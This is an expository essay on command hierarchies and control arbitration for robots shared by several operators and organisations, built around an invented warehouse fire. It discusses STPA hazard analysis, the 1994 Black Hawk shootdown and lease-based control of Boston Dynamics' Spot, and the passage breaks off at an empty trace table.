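# Command hierarchies in robotic deployments with many operators, organisations and machines

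## What a chain of command consists of when some members are machines

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates through which orders pass down an organisation and reports pass up. It settles in advance who may give orders to whom and who is responsible for what happens. Armies, police forces, fire services and ships' crews rely on one, and factories and warehouses use a less formal version. Robots now take part in much of this work, and often several people from more than one organisation have some control over the same robot. An *operator* is a person who directs or supervises one or more robots during a task, and the *operating organisation* is the company or service that runs the robots.

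A chart of the chain of command can simply place a robot at the bottom, under its operator. Whether this makes the deployment safer or anyone more accountable for it depends on things the chart doesn't show, such as what the operator can see and whose commands the software accepts.

### A warehouse fire

An invented case helps keep the parts distinct. A fire breaks out at night in a large warehouse. The fire service arrives, and its senior officer becomes incident commander, the person in charge of the scene. One of her firefighters uses a handheld control unit to drive a tracked ground robot fitted with a camera and a hose. A police team (a pilot and a camera operator, under a sergeant) flies a drone above the roof to look for hot spots and people. Inside, forty mobile robots that belong to the warehouse's owner were carrying pallets when the alarm went off. The owner's night manager is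 in the car park with a tablet. The vendor, the company that sold the robots, supervises them remotely. One of its employees, in another city, is responsible for all forty, but his screen shows the cameras of only two at a time.

| Robot | Who or what normally directs it | Who or what else could plausibly give it an order |
|---|---|---|
| The fire service's ground robot | The firefighter with the control unit | The incident commander, through that firefighter; a colleague who picks up a spare control unit |
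| The police drone | The pilot, with the camera operator turning the camera | The sergeant; the incident commander, by asking the police; the drone's own return-home function if the radio link fails |
| The owner's forty mobile robots | Warehouse software, which assigns the transport jobs | The vendor's remote supervisor; the night manager, from the tablet; the fire alarm, if someone has wired it to the fleet; a firefighter who presses the stop button on a robot's casing |

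In a warehouse fire, several people have sensible reasons to give the robots orders. The incident commander wants the aisles clear for her crew, the night manager wants the stock moved away from the flames, and the vendor's supervisor wants the robots parked where they won't be damaged. The warehouse software also keeps assigning pallets because nobody has switched it off.

### Control, command and the terms around them

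*Control* means influencing what a robot does through a loop of perceiving the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. The firefighter sees a fallen rack on her screen, decides to go left, moves the stick and watches the result. If the picture freezes, she can still move the stick, but the loop is open because she can't see what the robot does. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes control from mere influence. An agent may still have influence but no longer have control when others influence the situation too strongly. The night manager has lost control in this sense if he sends a robot to the loading dock and the warehouse software keeps calling it back for the next pallet.

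*Command* is the right to set a robot's or a team's goals and limits, together with the duty to answer for them. *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), by the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann, defines command more broadly as the creative expression of human will in the service of a mission, so that even the most junior soldier can command, alone and with nobody to order. This definition reflects the role of improvisation, but it separates command from any office, and people at a fire need to know whose orders count before anyone improvises.

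The remaining terms are easier to define together:

- *Ability* is the skill, information, time and tools that a person or machine needs to exercise control.
- *Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do or to order.
- *Change authority* is the authority to alter who, or what, holds control.
- *Responsibility* is a duty, assigned beforehand, to see that something is done properly.
- *Accountability* is having to explain an outcome afterwards and bear the consequences.

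Older partnerships show how ability, authority and responsibility can differ between partners. When a parent and a young child walk hand in hand to a busy road, the child can walk well but cannot judge the traffic, so she does not get to decide when to cross. If something goes wrong, people hold the parent entirely responsible.

A horse is stronger and faster than its rider, but the rider normally decides where they go. She can control the horse closely with a tight rein or leave most of the movement to it with a loose one, and either way she keeps most of the responsibility. In an emergency, the horse may swerve before she has noticed the danger. The breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the range people accept in a horse. This is the closest of the older partnerships to the warehouse robots, where the vendor's supervisor is like a rider keeping a very loose rein.

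A captain has change authority over a co-pilot, which means the captain can take over at any time, even when the co-pilot is flying the aircraft and is the better pilot that day. If an inexperienced co-pilot causes an accident, people will usually hold the captain responsible as well. The police sergeant may have the same authority over her drone pilot, and the same responsibility, even if she has never flown a drone.

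### Matching duty to power, and power to ability

One rule of consistency ties the terms together. Ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so we compare them by the parts of a task that each covers. Nobody should be responsible for a part she has no right to direct, because that would be unfair to her. Giving her the right to direct a part she cannot handle would endanger others, so her authority should not extend beyond her ability.

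The vendor's supervisor fails this test because his ability does not match his responsibility and authority. He is responsible for forty robots and can send commands to any of them from his console. But if he has to decide whether a robot can leave its aisle without running into a firefighter crawling along a hose, he can judge this only for the two robots whose cameras he has open, and must guess for the other thirty-eight.

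The vendor could fairly reply that ability includes the resources at a person's disposal, and that each robot carries sensors and software that stop it in front of obstacles. On an ordinary night, one person with two video windows may well be enough to deal with the occasional jammed wheel. Whether the supervisor meets the rule therefore depends on the situation, and the answer can change within five minutes. If smoke blinds the sensors, he loses the ability they gave him, and this may happen across a large part of the fleet at once. The vendor could bring his ability back in line with his duty by putting more people on shift (at two views each, twenty would cover the fleet) or by installing cameras under the roof. It could also limit his duty to the robots he is watching, but then somebody else has to take on the rest.

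European product law contains a version of this test. In the consolidated text of its Machinery Regulation, the European Union (2026) distinguishes the driver, who is responsible for a machine's movement, from the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor can act remotely only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Manufacturers must build the system so that these actions work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The supervisor's authority is thus limited to what they are able to supervise. On the vendor's console, the buttons for thirty-eight robots would stop working unless roof cameras or some other indirect view covered them.

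Read literally, the clause also removes the remote stop, the one order most people would want the supervisor to be able to give in thick smoke. Another clause partly fills that gap by requiring the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone orders an action remotely. Older fleets may be exempt from both requirements. The new regulation does not apply retroactively to machines that suppliers lawfully placed on the market under the previous directive before 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's compliance guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

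The rule of consistency forbids responsibility without authority but permits authority without responsibility. Pigeau and McCann object to both. They argue that competency, authority and responsibility should rise together. They call accepting responsibility without having authority "ineffectual command", and holding authority without accepting responsibility "dangerous command". They support this scheme with argument and examples rather than measurements. Their main example of ineffectual command is General Roméo Dallaire, who led the United Nations force in Rwanda with a strong sense of duty but too little power to act on it. Dangerous command matters a great deal for robots, because a machine can hold authority but cannot accept responsibility.

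### One superior, and not too many subordinates

*Unity of command* is the rule that each person or machine takes orders from one superior at a time. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches it as part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), the country's common framework for handling emergencies. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* page about chain of command defines it as each individual reporting to only one designated supervisor, to eliminate the confusion that conflicting instructions cause. A firefighter who hears two contrary orders can ask which one counts. But if the night manager orders robot 17 to the loading dock and the vendor's supervisor orders it to stay put, the robot will follow whichever order its software ranks first, or whichever arrived last, and each may remain unaware of the other's order.

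The rule allows several controllers. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, describes the military arrangement as allowing many control relationships but at most one command relationship (SCSP, 2024). In the drone team, for example, the pilot steers and her colleague turns the camera, but both answer to the sergeant.

Unity of command also doesn't stop superiors in the same chain from intervening. Pigeau and McCann repeat the historian Martin van Creveld's description of a company commander in a firefight in Vietnam, with his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each had a proper place in the chain. With live video from a drone, a senior officer can be in the same position without leaving the office.

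*Span of control* is the number of people or robots that one person can direct adequately. FEMA instead counts the subordinates who report directly to a supervisor. Its *NIMS Management Characteristic* page on span of control gives one supervisor to five subordinates as the optimum, and its *NIMS Management* page gives a range of three to seven. The limit keeps supervisors from losing touch with the people they nominally direct. When the number becomes unmanageable, the supervisor can appoint subordinate supervisors or redistribute the people.

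FEMA offers the one-to-five ratio as a guideline for incident staff, so using it mechanically to conclude that the owner's forty robots need eight supervisors would be a misuse. FEMA's *Lesson 3* lists factors that can change the ratio, including the nature of the task, the hazards, and the distance between personnel and resources. On the night of the fire, the task and the hazards made supervision harder for the vendor's supervisor, and the distance was already a problem. A ratio that was tolerable for moving pallets may therefore not be tolerable for an evacuation.

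### Three hierarchies that may not match

Suppose the incident commander wants to know who can stop robot 17. According to the *organisation chart*, she is in charge of the scene, and the night manager, who speaks for the owner, should do as she asks. The vendor's supervisor is not on the fire service's chart.

The *permissions in the software* give another chain of command. Rank here depends on user accounts and paired control units, and the incident commander has neither. The supervisor can stop the robot, and perhaps a junior technician at the vendor with an administrator password can too. That technician can also change everyone else's permissions, so he has the most authority to make changes, even though he may be off duty and not named in any plan for the fire.

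The *legal assignment of duties* follows a third pattern, set by product law, workplace law and the contract between owner and vendor. It determines who must ensure that the robots are safe, and that person may have no login and no role at the scene.

The three hierarchies can each be clear and still disagree, and security rules can widen the gap between them. Under the European Union regulation, remote-controlled machines must respond only to signals from the intended control units. This is a sensible protection against strangers taking over a machine, but someone chooses those units long before the fire, and the fire service's equipment is unlikely to be among them. The incident commander's order then has to go by voice to the night manager, by telephone to the supervisor in another city, and from his console to the robot. If the telephone fails, she still has full authority over the scene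 but no control over robot 17, a problem that the organisation chart alone would not show.

People can sometimes work around such a mismatch because they also respond to trust. Pigeau and McCann distinguish legal authority, which a formal body assigns, from personal authority, which colleagues grant to someone with experience and character. A veteran firefighter can wave a stranger out of a doorway without any formal right to do so, but a robot's access list doesn't account for personal authority.

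### Why a robot is an odd link

A robot can do much of what a subordinate does. It can receive orders, and a fleet can pass them on, as when software turns the instruction to clear aisle six into separate routes for a dozen machines. A robot can also refuse an order, in the limited sense that it will stay where it is if its sensors detect a person ahead, whatever the supervisor sends. Engineers chose the conditions for refusal, possibly years earlier, and the robot does not judge whether the order was proper.

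The comparison with human subordinates gets difficult when machines pass orders on. Pigeau and McCann hold that an officer who relays an order unchanged is controlling, and that she commands only when she interprets the order and alters it to suit the situation. Fleet software that works out its own routes around a fire seems to do something similar. Pigeau and McCann would not call this command, because they assume, as they acknowledge, that only humans command. They support this assumption partly by claiming that only people can think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, which was easier to claim in 2002 than it is now. Their other argument, that only people accept responsibility, has held up better, and it does not depend on how clever the machine is.

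They also describe how automation affects the people nearby. An automated system with the authority to act quickly falls into the category of dangerous command, because it has power and cannot answer for it. Everyone still expects the human commander to answer for what happens, but the commander now has less authority than before and moves towards ineffectual command. Suppose the warehouse software steers all forty robots away from the heat and into the corridor that the firefighters are using. The supervisor did not choose that route and may not have seen it, yet he is officially in charge of the shift. The software's logs may help investigators reconstruct the decision, but nobody can discipline the software, sue it or make it ashamed.

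Emergency services also use the word "accountability" to mean keeping track of who and what is on scene, which can hide the problem. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* page on common terminology lists check-in and check-out among the principles of accountability, along with personal responsibility. Checking a robot in and out is easy, because someone can enter it on the board when it goes in and cross it off when it comes out. The board then shows where the robot is, even if nobody has agreed to answer for what it does inside.

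Accountability therefore has to fall on a person rather than the robot, and the nearest person is often the wrong one. Flemisch and colleagues would hold people accountable only if they had enough ability, authority and autonomy to control the situation. That seems to excuse the supervisor on the night of the fire for at least thirty-eight of his robots, but other people may still be accountable. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who, at the moment of the crash, could no longer steer well enough to avoid it, but who remains blameworthy because he chose to drink knowing that he would have to drive. Someone at the vendor made a comparable choice, with time to think, when they decided that one person with two camera views could supervise forty robots.

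## How unclear command turns into an accident

Suppose one of the forty warehouse robots runs into a firefighter. Investigators would probably look for a broken part or a careless person, but they might find that the brakes worked, the vendor's supervisor followed his procedure, and the night manager had a good reason for his order. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains such accidents with a theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible cause of that failure.

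### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson uses *controller* broadly, for machines as well as for people who steer or command. Any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, and feedback about what the process is doing. It also needs a model of the process's current state and of how that state can change. A thermostat's model may contain little more than the current and desired temperatures, while air traffic control needs a model with many variables.

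Controllers choose their actions using a model of the system they control, so they can choose sensibly and still cause a disaster when that model is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave its mooring because he mistakenly believed its doors were closed. The Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing that had not happened and shut down the descent engines.

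Leveson sorts unsafe control into four types, and the vendor's supervisor could commit any of them. He can send a robot into a corridor full of firefighters, fail to stop a robot already heading there, stop it too late, or release the stop too soon. Leveson also covers cases where a controller gives the right order but the process doesn't carry it out, perhaps because the radio link has failed.

She repeats a principle from systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. The supervisor's measuring channel for thirty-eight of his robots is a set of icons on a map, and more skill or a higher rank would not improve it.

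The same loop exists higher up, where managers control the people who control the machines. A refinery manager needs a model of how well staff are trained and how well they maintain the safety equipment. Whoever at the vendor decided that one person could supervise forty robots also relied on a model, probably of quiet nights with an occasional jammed wheel. That model could stay wrong for years if nobody reported how the supervisor coped on a bad night.

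### Why two competent controllers can be unsafe together

When two controllers share a system, each has its own model of it, and the models have to agree with each other as well as with the facts. Leveson's example is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. During the approach, one pilot switched off his flight director, a display that guides the crew's flying, and assumed his colleague would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have held the airspeed, as the recommended procedure required. Either setting made sense if both pilots used it, but the co-pilot left his on. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft therefore went into a different descent mode, which contributed to its crashing short of the runway.

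Leveson adopts the French psychologist Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents are most likely in two kinds of place. An *overlap area* is where two controllers influence the same process, as the Bangalore pilots did, or as happened in the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany. A *boundary area* is where two separately controlled processes meet. Leplat describes an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed the furnace's state to transport workers stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

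A study of the steel industry that Leplat cites found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of joint activity, although such areas made up only a small part of all activity. This suggests that sharing a process is dangerous, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the danger comes from divided control and how much from the work itself, since jobs that need two teams may be more hazardous anyway.

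Another of Leveson's sources, Faverge, suggests that trouble at a boundary grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The warehouse does badly by that measure because the night manager works for the owner and the supervisor works for the vendor. They have no common manager, and only a contract connects them.

### A method for finding dangerous combinations

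Leveson turned her theory into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure for finding hazards before an accident. According to Leveson's *STPA Handbook* (2018), STPA assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the controllers and their loops, lists the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could occur.

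Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give an example in which software proposes a plan for a fleet of drones and a human operator approves it. The unsafe action is approving the plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One possible cause is that the software updates its proposal so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it, which someone looking only at the operator would mistake for slowness.

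Ordinary STPA gives less guidance on teams, whose members share authority and pass it around. For his doctorate at MIT, Andrew Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extended it into a method called STPA-Teaming. The extended method looks for four kinds of fault in a team's authority. In the warehouse they might look like this:

- **Gap:** nobody gives an order that the situation requires, because each person thinks that it is someone else's job.
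- **Overlap:** two people can give the same order to the same robot, and neither knows what the other has checked.
- **Transfer:** authority over a robot passes from one person to another while the robot is still carrying out an order.
- **Mismatch:** the authorities do not fit together, for example when one person may order what another may forbid and nothing settles whose word counts.

The analyst first draws the control structure, which shows who can act on what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then adds the ways the team collaborates, of which Kopeikin distinguishes nine. Controllers may coordinate as peers, keep their models of the situation aligned, share authority or transfer it. They may also close a control loop together, as when the police camera operator supplies the picture the pilot steers by. The other four are changes during the task in who has which authority, who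 ranks above whom, who belongs to the team and who is connected to whom.

The next task is to list combinations of actions across the whole team. If each of *n* controllers can either take or not take each of *m* actions, the number of combinations is

2^(n × m)

Two controllers with two actions have 16 combinations, and three controllers with four actions have 4,096. Differences in timing add more cases. For two controllers with two actions, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings in which one controller starts or ends an action before the other starts or ends theirs. In each case, the analyst asks whether the combination could lead to harm in some situation.

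Nobody can do this by hand for a real team, so Kopeikin prunes the list with an algorithm that automates part of the search. The algorithm works by abstraction, which means temporarily leaving out any detail that makes no difference to the hazard.

For each dangerous combination that remains, the analyst asks how each controller could have arrived at this action given what they knew, and which of the nine forms of collaboration could have broken down. The analyst then considers the common causes from ordinary STPA, such as lost commands, bad sensors or a machine that does not respond. From the answers, the analyst writes safety constraints and can trace each one back to the combination that made it necessary.

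Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and reports finding causal factors that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. That is encouraging, but a second analysis of a complicated system will often find something new whatever the method, and Kopeikin, who did this one, invented the method. A fairer comparison would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of hours. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), has since applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that must keep laser beams pointed at each other to communicate. She too found scenarios caused by flawed coordination, alongside others caused by failed components. Her thesis shows that a second person can use the method, but it is not an independent check because it also comes from Leveson's circle at MIT.

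Engineers will need a method like this. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions between controllers in the aerospace literature. In their sample, designs not yet in service involved more complex collaboration than systems already flying, though they caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

### Two people and one loading bay

During the warehouse fire, Robot 17 is standing in aisle six when the incident commander asks for the aisle to be cleared. The nearest free space is the loading bay, but a fire crew may come in through the bay at any moment, and the robot's sensors can't detect obstacles through the smoke. The night manager can order the robot into the bay from his tablet, and the vendor's supervisor can do so from his console.

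Two controllers and one action give four combinations: neither man orders the robot in, only the manager does, only the supervisor does, or both do. Forbidding the robot to enter is a second action, which raises the number to sixteen. Some of these make no sense, because one man would have to order the robot in and forbid it to enter at the same time. If the software rejects those, each man can order, forbid or do nothing, which leaves nine combinations. Which man sent the robot makes no difference to a firefighter in the bay, so the analyst can treat the two men as interchangeable for now, which reduces the nine to six.

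The table shows three of the six combinations, plus a case of bad timing. It leaves out the cases where both men forbid the robot to enter, or one forbids it and the other does nothing, because the result is the same as if neither had ordered it in. It also leaves out the case where one man wrongly orders the robot in and the other does nothing, because ordinary STPA would find that error by looking at the first man alone.

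| Combination | When it is dangerous | Possible harm | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither man orders the robot in | The bay is empty and a crew needs aisle six | The robot blocks the crew's way out | Gap |
| Both men order it in | Firefighters have just entered the bay | Each man takes the other's order as a sign that someone has checked the bay, and the robot hits a firefighter | Overlap |
| One man orders it in and the other forbids it | The robot has reached the bay door | The robot stops in the doorway, or moves back and forth, and blocks the hose crew | Mismatch |
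| The manager orders it in while handing it over to the supervisor | Firefighters enter the bay after the order | The manager thinks the robot is no longer his, the supervisor does not know about the order, and neither stops the robot | Transfer |

Failing to give an order can be as dangerous as giving a wrong one, and it is harder to spot afterwards because it leaves no log entry. The supervisor might leave robot 17 alone because his console shows it as stationary and free of faults. The night manager, who has never spoken to the supervisor, might hear the incident commander's request but assume that the supervisor is dealing with it, because his tablet lists the robot as "under remote support". Alternatively, one of them may have sent the order, but the wireless link dropped out in the heat.

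When the fire alarm goes off, each robot should have one named person in charge, and both screens should show that person's name. This builds unity of command into the software and would address a good part of the table. But if the person named is the supervisor, and he has no camera in aisle six, the robot may still block the crew's way out. Showing his name would make it clear who was responsible for moving the robot, but that is more useful to a later inquiry than to the evacuation.

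### The Black Hawk shootdown

Leveson's longest example is a military accident that involved no robots. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq and patrolled a no-fly zone there. On 15 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the area for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all twenty-six people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were highly experienced, and the identification and communication equipment was apparently working. An AWACS radar aircraft, whose crew was responsible for identifying and directing the traffic, was also flying.

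An unbroken chain of command ran from the commanding general through the air commander, a mission director on the ground and an officer aboard the AWACS to the pilots. The rules of engagement were designed to slow down any confrontation. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to pass the details to the officer on the AWACS or, if they could not reach him, to its crew, so that someone had time to check.

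But control over the helicopters was split. The air commander had *tactical control* of every aircraft in the zone and so directed their movements. The Army's coordination centre had *operational control* of the Black Hawks and so gave them their tasks. The Army flew them from one base in Turkey, and the Air Force ran everything else from another. The two bases communicated poorly, and their common superior was far above both. Unity of command permits such a split, but the split works only if each side knows what the other is doing.

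Inside the AWACS, the officer in charge of surveillance thought that she had to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, the southern edge of the no-fly zone. The controller for the area to the north thought that she was tracking aircraft there too, and acted on that belief. Leveson classes this as overlapping responsibility, but it left a gap, because each could assume that the helicopters were the other's job. Someone had also drawn up a list of aircraft types that could not receive the fighters' jam-resistant radio mode, so that the F-15 pilots would use ordinary radio with them. The Black Hawks should have been on the list but were not, so their crews could not hear the fighters' broadcasts.

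Part of the trouble had built up slowly. When the mission changed in 1991, headquarters ordered a new plan to match, but three years later investigators found no evidence that anyone had updated the plan. A man key to communication between the Army and the Air Force also left and nobody took over his duties, which in Kopeikin's terms was a failed transfer.

The organisers had foreseen that new AWACS crews would not know local practice, so they stationed experienced instructors in Turkey to fly with each crew on its first mission. The shootdown happened on a new crew's first day, and the extra supervision did not prevent it, although instructors or permanent staff were on board. One possible reason is that the instructors could pass on local practice but could not fix a division of duties that nobody had noticed was broken.

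This case is a weak test of the theory. Leveson chose it herself, partly because two books and several official documents had covered it so thoroughly, and a theory that looks for flawed control at every level will find some in almost any disaster examined this closely. The evidence is also unclear on the point that matters most here, because witnesses contradicted one another about who had the authority to decide. Leveson leaves open whether they were really confused or were justifying themselves afterwards. The case does count against the simpler idea that a complete chain of command and competent people are enough to prevent an accident, since both were present.

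The investigation identified 130 factors in the accident. Only the senior director aboard the AWACS faced a court martial, which acquitted him. Leveson concludes that learning more about an accident makes it harder to hold one person or part responsible, but easier to prevent the next accident. She concedes that her models will probably be of no use in lawsuits. Anyone who wants a chain of command to provide both safety and someone to blame may need a different kind of inquiry for each.

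### Drone operators in training

In the Norwegian study *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to people who direct robots together. They used STPA-Coordination, another extension of STPA, to examine a five-day certification course for operators of the Valkyrie drone swarm. The method checks a team against nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

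The trainees took turns in two roles while managing up to three drones. The mission operator assigns tasks and watches the results, and the vehicle operator handles launch, landing and batteries. Stensrud and colleagues drew on voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings, and focused on two flying sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts cut one session short, and the crew completed the other despite low cloud and poor visibility.

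Operators occasionally misread whether a colleague was giving them an order or talking to them as an equal, particularly when they were switching roles. This contributed to delays and wrong expectations. The speaker had held the other role a few minutes earlier, so a listener may have been unsure whether "drone two should come back" was a remark or an instruction. Trainees also missed cues when the system announced too many detections, and they were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue with its task. These difficulties arose even though the operators in both sessions followed the syllabus and guidelines they had been taught, as Leveson's theory would predict.

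Stensrud and colleagues propose that the interface should show each task's status and who has command authority in which role, and that training should include more demanding scenarios. The evidence for these remedies is thin. They do not say how many operators took part, how often anyone misread an order, or how long the delays lasted. They conclude that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" the clarity of authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also claim that their method is more complete than informal methods could be, but they did not try an informal method on the same sessions. They work for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which itself runs the Valkyrie programme. The study does establish that confusion over who is commanding occurs in real drone teams of a few people, in training, with no enemy and no second organisation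 involved.

### Possible causes and their frequency

None of these analyses estimates how likely an accident is. The warehouse table doesn't show whether the mismatch at the bay door will happen once a month or once in a thousand years, which an owner with money for only one improvement would want to know. This limitation is part of the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI systems, explains that when analysts list unsafe actions, they do not yet try to establish causes or check whether safeguards already exist. The list can therefore be long, and can mix serious dangers with ones that somebody dealt with years ago.

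Leveson replies that the numbers from other methods are not much good either. Conventional risk assessment multiplies the probabilities of individual failures. This suits valves and bearings, which fail at rates that engineers can count. She finds attempts to extend it to software, management and complex human decisions disappointing, and suspects that they may lead to a dead end. It is hard to say what the failure rate would be for two people each thinking that the other is tracking a helicopter. Prevention also doesn't always need a probability. Showing the name of the person in charge on two screens costs little, and the vendor can do it without knowing how many accidents it will prevent.

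This reply works for cheap remedies but is much less convincing for expensive ones, such as putting twenty supervisors on the night shift, because the owner then has to weigh one hazard against another and against the cost. A bad estimate may mislead her, but without any estimate she will still rank the hazards, probably by how vivid they seem. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) argue that assuring the safety of new human-machine teams in aviation requires a body of relevant, reproducible research. Much of that research is still missing for teams of operators and robots.

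People can at least use the analysis to decide what to count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for an AI coding agent inside a company. It applies system-theoretic methods as far as public information allows, then lists the disclosures that would take the analysis further. The warehouse vendor could use its own logs to count how often two accounts send contradictory orders to one robot within a minute, and how often a handover takes place while a robot is moving. If it also recorded who was in charge of each robot, it could measure how long robots stood in an alarm with nobody in charge. A year of these records from ordinary nights would show which events in the table already happen, though not the risk in a fire.

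## Whose order a robot follows

*Arbitration* is the rule or software that decides between conflicting orders, such as those robot 17 gets from the night manager and the vendor's supervisor. If programmers don't choose a rule, the system will still have one, often that the latest order wins. If both operators then keep repeating their orders, the robot may go back and forth between the bay and the aisle until one of them stops.

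### Locks and leases

An *exclusive lock* is the strictest remedy. An operator claims the robot, and if the software grants the claim, it accepts orders only from that operator from then on. Factories have a mechanical version. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a mode selector for industrial robots that users can lock in each position, for example with a removable key. Each position allows only one control or operating mode. A technician who turns the key to manual and keeps it can be fairly sure nobody will switch the arm to automatic while she works on it. However, if she takes the key home, her colleagues can't change the mode either.

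A *lease* is a lock that runs out unless the holder keeps renewing it. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes leases on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. To drive Spot, a program acquires the lease and then sends regular "keep-alive" signals. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another program may acquire it. If the first program resumes its signals before another program acquires the lease, the lease becomes fresh again.

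Spot also rejects commands that carry an outdated lease. Each new lease has a higher number than the one before, so if the network delays an order sent under lease 5 until lease 6 is in use, Spot ignores it. A holder can delegate by issuing a sub-lease, for example to the navigation software, which then issues another to the service that moves the legs. The lease lists every client that has held it, which could help an investigator, but a client is a program, and the investigator will also want to know who was using it.

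A lease can fail by letting an attentive operator lose the robot when the radio link is poor, or by letting an inattentive operator keep it when the link is good. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot, explains that its agent program keeps the lease for as long as the program is running and no other client takes it, so the signals would still arrive on time if the operator were asleep.

### Rank and pre-emption

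Under *ranking by role*, the software receives orders labelled with each sender's role and passes on the one from the highest role, regardless of when it arrived. This can work well inside a single organisation. In the warehouse, though, the night manager and the supervisor have no common superior, so their ranking depends on whoever configured the software. Ranking also cannot separate two people with the same role, and it ignores what each sender can see. If the supervisor ranks higher, the software passes on his order even when he is guessing about aisle six and the manager is standing at the end of it.

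Under *pre-emption*, someone with a higher role can take the robot from its current holder in the middle of a task. The software checks the claimant's rank, transfers control and then rejects the previous holder's orders. Spot also allows a forced takeover, but it does not check rank. Boston Dynamics wants this feature used only by a human who knows what they are taking control from.

Third-party software shows how easily this exception can become routine. Boston Dynamics uses "acquire" for a request that works only when the robot has no owner. In DroneDeploy's software, "acquire" takes the lease by force if another client owns it. A 2021 tutorial by UW Robot Learning includes the forced take as an ordinary step in starting Spot, after clearing the emergency stop and before switching on the power. A comment in the code compares it to "hijack" in the operator's interface. This does little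 harm in a laboratory with one robot and one user. But if every operator's program starts this way, the lease no longer protects anyone, because the latest claim wins again.

### Separate rights for separate functions

Two people can share a robot if each has the right to control a different part of it. The software then checks which part an order concerns and whether the sender has the right to control it. Spot's lease on the whole body, for example, divides into leases on the arm, the gripper and the legs.

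NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, applies the same idea to ground stations from different countries or services. It distinguishes five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's pictures and data through another system |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control the flight, except for launch and recovery |
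| 5 | Control the flight, including launch and recovery |

One station can therefore fly a drone at level 4 while another operates its camera at level 3. A commander who only needs to watch can have level 1 or 2, which gives no right to move the drone or its camera.

This arrangement can fail because the functions affect each other physically. Suppose the police camera operator is following someone across the warehouse roof when the pilot turns sharply to avoid the smoke. The person disappears from the picture, although both officers stayed within their rights. One operator may also extend Spot's arm just as another walks the robot through a narrow door. A check on who holds which function will not detect these conflicts, so the operators have to talk to each other or the software has to model how the functions interact.

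### A stop command open to everyone

A stop command can work without any ranking, because anyone can press the button and the robot stops no matter who holds the lease. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* lists Spot's software stop separately from its lease. The stop has its own keep-alive mechanism, so losing contact can also trigger it.

A stop fails most obviously when the command never arrives. *News About Changes in Robot Standards*, from the US robotics trade association A3, describes this problem in wireless pendants, the handheld units that technicians use to program and move a robot arm. A pendant's stop button doesn't work as an emergency stop when the pendant isn't connected. In an emergency, someone may grab a disconnected pendant that looks ready to use, press the red button and lose several seconds before realising that nothing has happened.

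### Two operators and a lost radio link

A short algorithm can combine most of these methods. Let *H* be the robot's holder, *L* the time of the holder's last signal, *t* the current time and *T* the length of the lease.

1. **Stop, from anyone:** stop the robot. Keep it stopped until someone resets the stop by hand. Resetting it does not start any movement.
2. **Keep-alive signal from *H*:** set *L* = *t*.
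3. **Every second:** if *t* − *L* ≥ *T*, treat the lease as stale, halt the robot and cancel its current order.
4. **Request for control from a person *s*:** grant it if there is no holder, if the lease is stale, or if *s* outranks *H*. Then set *H* = *s* and *L* = *t*, cancel any earlier order and show the new holder's name on every screen.
5. **Movement order from *s*:** carry it out only if *s* = *H*, the lease is fresh and no stop is in force. Otherwise reject it and tell *s* who the holder is.

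In the following trace, the night manager and the vendor's supervisor have equal rank. The lease lasts three seconds and the holder's device sends a signal every second. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. These figures are invented.

| Second | What arrives | Decision | Robot 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
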